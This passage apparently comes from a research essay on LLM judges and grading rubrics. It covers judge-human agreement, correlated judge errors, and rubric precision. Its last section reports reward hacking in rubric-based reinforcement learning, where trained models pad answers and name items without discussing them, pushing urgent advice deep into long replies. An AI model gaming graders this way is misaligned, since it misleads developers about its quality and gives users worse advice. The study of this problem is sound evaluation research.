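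DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the judge's and the clinician's stated reasons in all cases where both found an answer incomplete. The two had the same main concern in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapping concerns in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. The judge only had to mention what the clinician had mentioned, so extra concerns didn't count against it.

The verdicts themselves also matched poorly. In the study, the judges scored a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

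However, there are several reasons to be cautious about the 24.6%. GPT-5 Mini, which classified the reasons, was also one of the three judges in the study, and it had only a few human-labelled examples to guide it. For one of the two datasets, HealthBench, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which checked answers against criteria that clinicians wrote. The study also gives no figure for how often two clinicians would name the same omission. A poor answer can omit many things, and two careful doctors might well pick different ones. Similarly, in the survey about simplifying 16/64, graders had at least three different reasons for giving the second student full credit.

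Whether the judge's reasons matter depends on how its output is used. If the verdict only goes into a leaderboard, coincidental agreement between the judge and the human adjudicator does little harm to the current scores, though it may not last when the answers change. If a program uses the judge's reasons to rewrite the answer, it will add a paragraph on preeclampsia and still leave out the falling weights.

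### Errors in common

Universities and courts often use several adjudicators because one person's mistake is unlikely to be everyone's. Developers use panels of LLM judges for the same reason. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If n graders have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their marks is worth as much as averaging the marks of

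n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. With ρ = 0, three graders are worth three. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth 1.5, and no number of additional graders would make the panel worth more than two.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the most direct evidence on this, including figures for people. Its main panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that, like the Decider, returns only probabilities. These are the weighted kappas on six datasets with several human raters:

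| Material | Machine graders with each other | Machine graders with human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat about factual topics | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat in an assigned persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

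In every row, the machine graders agree more with each other than with the human labels. In all but the first, they also agree with each other more than a human rater agrees with the other raters. They match the labels slightly better than a single human does on four of the six datasets, but their remaining errors are more alike than those of human raters.

The paper then examined Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven datasets. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. About half would have done so if the judges' errors had been independent of Jev's. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the wrong answer almost as often. For the Decider's most confident errors, the repeat rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

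On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of those "errors" may be defensible verdicts that most of the raters rejected. But the LLM judges also repeated Jev's errors on items where all the raters agreed, so disagreement among raters can't explain all of the errors.

Panels gained little as a result. The panel's middle verdict didn't clearly beat its most accurate member in any version of the experiment. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, describes a similar finding by Williams and colleagues, who compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of them, and combining the judges brought limited improvement. In the psychology essays, averaging three models from different companies didn't remove the pull towards the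 middle, because all three had it.

Even when LLM judges agree unanimously, a human expert may not agree with them. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and had four LLMs reply. Four LLM judges from different companies then decided whether each reply handled the missing information properly, for instance by asking a question or qualifying its advice. All four judges approved 31 of a sample of 50 replies. One clinician, who hadn't seen their verdicts, rejected 8 of those 31, and another rejected 5.

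People also share blind spots, especially if they trained together. But the low human agreement in the table suggests that much of their error is individual, and averaging removes individual error.

### Asking, conferring and appealing

A human adjudicator who doesn't understand a criterion can ask what it means. If a physician grading the chest-pain reply is unsure how soon "seek care" means, she can write to the developer and apply the answer, such as "the same day," to every later reply. The usual prompt for an LLM judge doesn't give it a way to ask.

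People can also confer, although this doesn't always resolve a disagreement. The five mathematicians who split over Erdős Problem 1051 still disagreed after discussing it. But if only one of them had graded the proof, it wouldn't have been clear that it was disputed.

Institutions usually offer some way to appeal a decision, which gives the work a second reading. Appealing an unfairly low mark to the same LLM would rarely help, because it would very likely give the same mark again. When OPRAISE had LLMs mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave an identical mark 99% of the time, Opus 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

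A second human reading often changes the mark, sometimes by a lot. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers independently marked each of 45 solutions to German legal cases. On a scale of 100, the highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The average gap between two of three marks is always two-thirds of the full range, so two reviewers differed by about 16 points on average. The pass mark is 50, so a solution near it could easily pass with one reviewer and fail with another. In an earlier study by Hufeld, 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams, and only 42% of grades were within one point of the solution's average on Germany's 18-point scale.

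The outcome of an appeal to one more person thus depends partly on chance. Having several people mark everything reduces the effect of chance. Nagl and colleagues put the reliability of their pooled reviews at 0.84, where 1 would mean that differences between reviewers had no effect on the result. With three reviews per solution, this corresponds to about 0.64 for a single reviewer. Pooling helps this much because the reviewers mostly didn't share the same errors.

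These studies also show human adjudicators working without most of their usual procedures. The reviewers of the legal solutions worked separately, as did Afrasyab's clinicians. An examination board might have discussed a 24-point gap and agreed on a mark. The official marks in the psychology study, however, had gone through the universities' normal moderation, so they are probably more consistent than a lone marker's.

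Giving reasons is the part of the procedure that LLMs imitate most easily. In the psychology study, LLMs wrote three to eight times as much feedback as human markers. When the researchers matched the feedback for length, students and staff in focus groups found it hard to tell which was written by a human. So a written explanation no longer distinguishes a human adjudicator. A student can still hold a human marker responsible for an explanation and get the mark changed if the explanation turns out to be wrong, which isn't possible with a model's text.

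Human institutions also have rules about who may judge whom, and an examiner would not be allowed to mark her own essay, however small the measured bias. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge of its own replies in Afrasyab's study, 14% of them counted as overconfident. With the three judges from other companies, 30% did. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5.5 judges all replies leniently. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimates that judging itself gave GPT-5.5 an advantage of about 10 percentage points, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Afrasyab, a physician, was one of the three human raters and has a disclosed conflict of interest, so the figures from the two independent clinicians deserve more weight.

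Most of these safeguards belong to the institution rather than the grader. A university could let an LLM give the first mark, send large disagreements to a person and keep the right of appeal. OPRAISE's advisory board accepted roughly this kind of use, provided a human has the final say over every mark. The report also warns that busy markers may defer to the machine's mark, in which case human review adds nothing. Convening a committee for each of a benchmark's thousands of replies is impractical, so the realistic alternative to a machine grader there is one or two hurried people.

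### Where machine graders hold up

When human marks differ this much, a machine grader can match a typical examiner without being very accurate. In the German study, the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average mark. The 23.9-point range implies that a reviewer's mark was on average 12 to 16 points away from the average of the other two. The judge was therefore closer to the human consensus than a typical reviewer was, although it had a slight advantage because it was compared with the average of three people instead of two.

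Nagl and colleagues also ran a formal replacement test devised by Calderon and colleagues. For each human reviewer, the test compares how closely the judge and that reviewer match the remaining reviewers. The judge passes if it does at least about as well as half of the humans. On solutions written by people, some of whom had AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each succeeded against three of the five reviewers and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded against two and failed. The other two judges each succeeded against at most one.

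A single reviewer therefore made the difference between passing and failing. Each reviewer had marked 7 to 21 of the solutions, fewer than the 50 to 100 that the test's designers recommend. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate runs from 15% to 95%. Nagl and colleagues call the result promising but not established.

GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against none of the five reviewers on solutions written by LLMs, and all the other judges also did worse on these solutions. The drop matters because the benchmark exists mainly to grade LLMs. The reason may be that LLMs write fluent solutions whose faults are harder to see, and the study reports long, shallow answers as a common failure of the strongest models. But this explanation is a guess, based on only 15 LLM-written solutions.

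When the criterion is clear, machine graders can match experts very closely. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three LLM judges read 95 simulated emergency consultations and decided whether the AI clinician had given in to the patient. The physicians reached a kappa of 0.936 with each other, and 0.957 and 0.936 with the panel. However, the form also had a label for replies that avoided the issue. One physician used it 5 times and the other 10 times, but the panel never did. The panel apparently gave evasive replies other labels, and it labelled more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did.

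Conventional software can also grade well if a guideline fixes the right answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that two oncologists reviewed a rule-based program's verdicts on LLMs' decisions about cancer cases and agreed with 228 of 245. They endorsed all nine verdicts of "incorrect", the program's harshest, but nine cases are only weak evidence that such verdicts are reliable.

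Human raters also answer easier questions than the ones they are asked. In HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot replies with human ratings, the ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Some correlation is expected because a wrong reply is seldom helpful, but one that high suggests that raters often recorded one general impression twice. In a set of long answers to everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer predicts 68.1% of the human labels. None of the machine graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did significantly better than that rule. ChatGPT's answers may have been better, or the raters may have liked how they read.

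Even expert adjudicators' decisions can be hard to reproduce. The software maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their own projects had merged years before. A machine grader that agreed with them 70% of the time might be doing about as well as anyone could.

### When the adjudicators split

Afrasyab's two independent clinicians show how much can depend on the choice of expert. One approved 26 of the 50 replies and the other approved 35. They disagreed on 13, so the more lenient clinician must have approved 11 replies that the stricter one rejected, while the opposite happened only twice. Careless mistakes would have gone both ways about equally. More likely, the clinicians had different standards for how much uncertainty a reply should express, which the criterion did not specify.

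| Grader | Replies approved | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The other clinician | | 0.47 | 0.47 |

All four judges are too lenient compared with the stricter clinician, who approved 52% of the replies, but only GPT-5.5 is clearly too lenient compared with the other, who approved 70%. Grok agreed with the stricter clinician more often than the second clinician did. Gemini's approval rate was almost the same as the lenient clinician's, but it agreed with that clinician least of the four judges, so it must have approved many replies that the clinician did not. These differences are rough because there were only 50 replies. The conversations were also partly defective, since most of the automatic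 cuts fell in the middle of a word and some left a question that could still be answered.

The way human ratings are rounded can change which grade counts as correct. For the learners' essays, the human label was the average of the raters' levels, rounded to a whole level. Nearly half of the averages fell exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider appears to mark almost half a level too low if halves are rounded up, but shows no bias if they are rounded down.

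When adjudicators read a criterion differently, the person who set the task has to decide what it meant, because a vote can't settle that. The correct verdict follows from that decision. The German legal study comes close to this, because the author of each case also marked its solutions. GPT-5.4-mini again passed the replacement test against those marks on human-written solutions and failed it on LLM-written ones.

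When a criterion leaves room for discretion, as with marks for style, several verdicts are correct. Nagl and colleagues recommend treating a legal grade as a range of plausible expert judgments, so that a machine grader is clearly wrong only when its mark falls outside the range. This standard is fair, but it can be too easy to meet. If experts typically differ by 24 points, a program that gives every solution the average mark without reading it will often fall inside the range. The bioscience LLMs came close to this, giving about 66 to weak and strong essays alike. Developers who check whether a grader's marks are plausible should therefore also check that it gives better work higher marks.

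## Whether more precise criteria prevent substitution

If graders disagree because a criterion can be read in several ways, the obvious remedy is to make it more precise. Rubric writers usually do this by defining terms, splitting broad criteria into yes-or-no items, describing what each level of a scale requires, and adding graded examples.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

"Advises the user to seek care" leaves open what counts as care, what counts as advice and how soon the user should go. For conversations in which the user may be having a heart attack, a developer could tighten it like this:

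| Change | Reading it removes | Reply that now fails |
|---|---|---|
| Define "care" as an ambulance or a hospital emergency department | Any kind of help counts | "Ask a pharmacist for something to relax the muscle" |
| Add "now" | Care at any later time counts | "See a doctor if it hasn't gone away by next week" |
| Add "whether or not the symptoms get worse" | Conditional advice counts | "Call an ambulance if the pain becomes severe" |
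| Add an item: "doesn't suggest that the symptoms are harmless" | Good advice counts even if the reply undercuts it | "Call an ambulance now, though it's almost certainly a strained muscle" |

The first three changes fit into one item: "tells the user to get emergency care now, whether or not the symptoms get worse". The original chest-pain reply fails both this item and the one about harmless symptoms.

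A yes-or-no item gives the same "unmet" to a reply that tells someone with chest pain to see a doctor next week and one that never mentions a doctor. Level descriptions can separate them, with 0 for no advice to get medical help, 1 for advice that allows a delay and 2 for advice to get emergency care now. A graded example helps with cases the descriptions don't clearly cover. If the prompt includes the "next week" reply with its mark of 1 and the reason for it, a judge can apply the same reason to "see your doctor tomorrow morning" and give that a 1 too.

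Splitting a criterion can also introduce a new reading that lets a bad reply pass. If the separate items were "mentions emergency care" and "conveys urgency", a reply that says "stop exercising immediately, and call an ambulance if you faint" would pass both, although it doesn't tell the user to get care now. A single item should cover both where to get care and when.

The rewritten criterion is also much narrower. A good reply about a mild cold would fail it, so the developer needs different criteria for different conversations. Someone with medical knowledge has to write them. The criterion still leaves some questions open, such as whether the right advice counts if it comes in the last of twenty paragraphs.

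### How much detail helps a judge

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges use such detail. They took eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria and gave the judges three kinds of prompt. The shortest contained only a request to rate the response's quality, the next named the criterion, and the longest also defined it and described each score. For comparison, they scored each response by its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Text that resembles a model's training data has low perplexity.

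These are some of the correlations with the human ratings:

| Judge | Perplexity | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo somewhat, but adding the definition and score descriptions brought almost no further improvement, and they made Phi-3 worse. For Mistral, perplexity did better than any prompt, even though a response's perplexity doesn't depend on the criterion. On text-quality criteria such as fluency, perplexity reached a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting a judge without a detailed rubric.

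More detailed prompts helped more on step-by-step reasoning problems than on news summaries. On the reasoning problems, the average correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.349 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.392 when it included the full rubric. On the summaries, it rose from 0.345 to 0.369 with the named criterion and 0.376 with the full rubric. Perhaps the models could already recognize a good summary without this detail, but not a missing step in an argument.

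The small gains may mean that judges ignore definitions, as Hu and colleagues found, or they might come from the human ratings. If the raters mostly recorded a general impression, a judge that applied the definition carefully wouldn't match them any better. Correlation with human ratings can't distinguish these explanations.

The models in that study are now outdated. The closest test on newer ones seems to be *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), though it also left out reasoning models. It compared several ways of using a rubric on material that people had already graded. The simplest put the whole rubric into one prompt. Another had an LLM break the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and a third had an LLM rewrite it in more detail.

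On 596 replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale with the single prompt, 23.5% with subcriteria and 43.6% with the rewritten rubric. On school essays, the three methods had similar errors of 13.4%, 13.6% and 13.1%. For 48 biology answers, the experts' rubric was already a list of items that judges could mark one at a time. Doing so reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. With so few questions, most of these differences could be due to chance, though it's plausible that weaker models benefit from handling one item at a time.

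Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default. That prompt already described every score, so their results don't show that vague criteria work as well as precise ones. The subcriteria may also have done badly because of their weights, which an algorithm set using synthetic answers, rather than their precision.

Modest evidence supports using graded examples. When Rao and Callison-Burch added five graded examples to the prompt for marking chemistry answers, 54 of the 819 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 32 changed from right to wrong. They also built 100 artificial chatbot conversations in which good and bad qualities conflict, such as a false reply that reads naturally. A judge that scores only overall quality should do badly on these. Gemini 3 Flash, marking each criterion separately, matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On the four criteria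 with ordered levels, it matched the label only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

The judge had more trouble with length than one might expect, recognising 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. Counting words is easy, but whether a reply is too long depends on how much the user needed, and marking length in a separate call didn't give the judge a standard for that. The test had no condition in which the judge marked all the criteria together, so it can't show how much separating them helped.

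### Consistency and validity

Detailed instructions have a clearer effect on consistency. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied this with a method from exam design. From a judge's ratings, they estimated a hidden quality θ for each response, using the model

P(rating ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here βₖ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of being rated k or higher, and α is how sharply the judge separates better responses from worse ones. Choi and colleagues ran each judge with its original prompt and with versions that had typos, extra line breaks or a few words replaced by synonyms. They calculated how much the judge's use of the scale varied between versions. They also calculated reliability, which is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between responses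 rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

On a set of dialogues, more detailed instructions usually made the judges less sensitive to these changes. Across six of the judges and five criteria, variation fell in 22 of 30 comparisons. GPT-4o's variation on "engagingness", for example, fell from 0.52 to 0.16. Choi and colleagues report only marginal gains in reliability, but even that seems to overstate the result, since reliability rose in 10 of the same 30 comparisons and fell in 18.

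Neither figure involves a human verdict. Consistency can improve while accuracy gets worse, as an invented example shows. Of 100 replies to users with urgent symptoms, 60 advise emergency care now, 25 suggest care later and 15 don't suggest care at all. The developer wants only the first 60 to pass. Judge A reads the vague criterion loosely and Judge B strictly.

| Criterion | A passes | B passes | Agreement | A correct | B correct |
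|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Advises the user to seek care" | 85 | 60 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| "Mentions getting medical help" | 85 | 85 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| "Tells the user to get emergency care now" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both precise criteria produce perfect agreement, but one of them makes Judge B worse. A developer who compared the criteria only by agreement would have no reason to choose the right one.

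### When the precise item is the easier question

A rubric author who wants consistent verdicts has an incentive to write items that anyone can check. Suppose the intended question is whether a chatbot gives safe dosing advice for a child's fever medicine, and the author splits it into "mentions dosage", "tells the parent to read the label" and "says when to call a doctor". A reply that recommends ten times the right dose can pass all three. The author has substituted an easier question when writing the rubric, even though the judge applies it correctly.

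To detect this, an evaluator has to change a safe dose in the reply into a dangerous one and check whether the total score falls. A flip test on the item itself, such as removing the dose, wouldn't reveal the problem, because the verdict on "mentions dosage" would change as it should.

The author could instead write the correct dose for this child into the item, so the judge would no longer need medical knowledge. But an expert must then write new items for every question, and may not foresee every good answer. For example, a reply that asks for the child's weight before recommending a dose would fail.

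Items can easily become too narrow in this way. Professional philosophers wrote the rubrics for MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas. The benchmark's instructions require each item to reflect what most good responses would include, without depending on one line of argument. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 public items against this rule and propose rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. This process changed 44% of the items, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

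Some of the original items combined several requirements, for example that a solution be "suitable and humane". Others required the response to raise a consideration and explain how it affected the reasoning. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the low scores came partly from the rubrics, and that the benchmark had underestimated models' moral reasoning.

The new items may also be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on the rewritten rubrics, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. An item that requires only a mention of a moral consideration is fairer to unusual arguments, but a response can pass it by mentioning the consideration without using it. Models did the checking, rewriting and grading, so the study can't settle whether the new items are fairer or just less demanding.

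### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Precise rubric items do not help graders assess qualities that the rubric leaves out. Developers increasingly have LLMs write rubrics, which makes long lists easy to produce. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, an LLM system generated a large pool of possible criteria for each of four legal review tasks. The pools covered 87.6% of the criteria in the experts' rubrics, but when an automatic ranking picked the top 60 for each task, coverage fell to 34.9%. A different choice of 60 could have covered 87.6%, so the system had generated most of the right criteria but ranked many of them too low.

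The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so a requirement that matters for one unusual contract would tend to rank near the bottom, although it may be what the client most needs the reviewer to check. An LLM decided which criteria matched, and no person verified its decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Experts also leave out criteria, partly because they don't know all of them until they have seen some work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changes their criteria. The developer in the chest-pain example might think of requiring the advice to come first only after reading a reply that puts it in the twentieth paragraph.

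Revising the rubric at that point is sensible, but the earlier and later verdicts are then based on different criteria, so the developer has to grade the old replies again. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits that pass validation can also shift a judge's preferences in areas the validation set doesn't cover.

### Letting the grader leave the question open

Since no one who writes a criterion will foresee every case, it may be better to let a grader report when the criterion doesn't settle a case. Rao and Callison-Burch allow the verdict "cannot assess", which they intended for responses that don't contain enough information. A developer could extend it to unclear criteria, but would still have to decide how the verdict affects the score.

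Suppose a reply can earn 5 points for advising care and 3 for asking about other symptoms. The judge can't assess the first item because its wording is unclear, and marks the second as met. If the program skips the first item, the reply scores 3/3, or 1, even though it may not have advised care. If the program counts that item as zero, the reply scores 3/8, or 0.375, and loses points because of a fault in the rubric.

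A judge also has to notice the ambiguity. Many don't seem to, since the relevance judges tested by Yu and colleagues were very confident even when they were wrong. Asking for a verdict under each of two readings doesn't require the judge to notice the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues did something similar to measure stability, giving judges conservative, neutral and permissive rules for the same item and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. If the strict and lenient verdicts match, the ambiguity doesn't affect the verdict on that reply. Otherwise, the developer can report both scores, which were 0.125 and −0.5 for the chest-pain reply under the earlier rubric.

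METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by reporting a separate time horizon for each treatment of cheating, but the resulting range of 11 to over 270 hours is hard to use. Giving two verdicts per item also doubles the amount of grading, and this method finds only the ambiguities that somebody has already written down as separate readings.

People can also review contested cases. Choi and colleagues mention a procedure by Jung and colleagues that escalates selected cases instead of accepting every verdict. In a hypothetical evaluation with 20,000 verdicts, strict and lenient readings of the criteria might give different results on 4% of them. Reviewing those 800 verdicts at three minutes each would take 40 hours.

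The 800 cases could take much less work to review if most of them depend on the same question. If 500 of them concern how soon "seek care" means, the person who wrote the criterion can decide this once, add the decision to the rubric and have the judge regrade all 500. Cases that require medical knowledge should go to a clinician instead. Two clinicians may still disagree, and cases in which all the judges confidently make the same mistake will never be sent for review.

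### Rubric scores as training rewards

The wording of a criterion matters more when its score is used as a training reward. If one way of passing the criterion is much easier than satisfying its purpose, the model will tend to learn the easier way.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics but did not influence the training.

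With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three panel members rejected items that the training judge had begun to mark as met. With the weaker judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

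GPT-5.4 sorted the 53,447 rejected verdicts by type of mistake. In 32.9%, the judge accepted a reply that had only some of the item's required parts. In 21.1%, the reply was on topic but didn't make the required claim. In 17.9%, the judge credited something the reply only implied. In most of these cases, the judge answered an easier question in place of a precise item. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

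A better judge didn't remove the faults in the rubric. Even when the model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's replies had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many rubric items rewarded including certain content, but few penalised adding false or useless material.

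*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal in medicine. Training raised a small model's score on detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which assess whether the reply gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and one didn't advise calling emergency services until more than 2,000 characters in.

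The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see what raised or lowered the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

This happens because most rubric scores are weighted sums. If the model satisfies item i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward is

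Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose three items have equal weight. The model gives the right triage advice 20% of the time, asks about other symptoms 90% of the time and mentions drinking water 50% of the time. Raising either the triage rate or the water rate by 50 percentage points adds 0.5/3, or about 0.167, to the reward. Mentioning water is far easier to learn, so training is likely to improve that first.

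If the reply earns the reward only when all three items hold, and the items are independent, the expected reward starts at 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09. Raising the water item to 100% adds 0.09 and raising the triage item to 70% adds 0.225, so the correct decision is now worth two and a half times as much as the reminder.

Grouping items this way, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Giving the whole checklist a single score recovered nearly 40%. The paper's full method rewrites each group of items as one description and adds conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel the group's credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. The untrained model still did much better on the physicians' criteria.

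*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a stricter judge can't by itself explain why the second set of scores falls while the training reward rises, because a fixed bias would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount. But a judge that penalizes length would give lower scores as the answers grew. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested for this by shortening answers by 42%, which left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the fall.

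A rubric's total score can also hide losses on some of its items. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some groups of related items systematically got lower scores as the total rose. Training favoured qualities with many items. Their remedy compares replies on each quality separately, and a second method uses overall preferences to look for qualities missing from the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* trains with a different random subset of items at each step, so the model never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training and can be combined with either approach.

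More accurate judging doesn't always produce a better-scoring model. Zhang and colleagues found that with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 helped training most often, although the judge was less accurate with them than with true-or-false verdicts. This is probably because the model learns from differences in score between replies to the same question, and true-or-false verdicts produce more ties. But the test scores also came from rubrics, so they don't show that the replies were better in ways the rubrics left out.

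Developers can get some warning without another judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the model was to write certain replies with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrank as the model learned to write as if it had the rubric, and this difference closely followed the panel's scores. The comparison can show when a weak judge has stopped being useful, but it can't reveal a missing criterion because the panel used the same rubric.

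To tell whether more precise criteria prevent substitution, developers need criteria kept out of training and comparisons made without a rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two LLM judges without rubrics both preferred the model that hadn't been trained on rubrics in medicine, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, so training on rubrics doesn't always make answers worse. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. No clinicians or scientists graded the answers, and another LLM judge would be a poor way to settle a disagreement that large.
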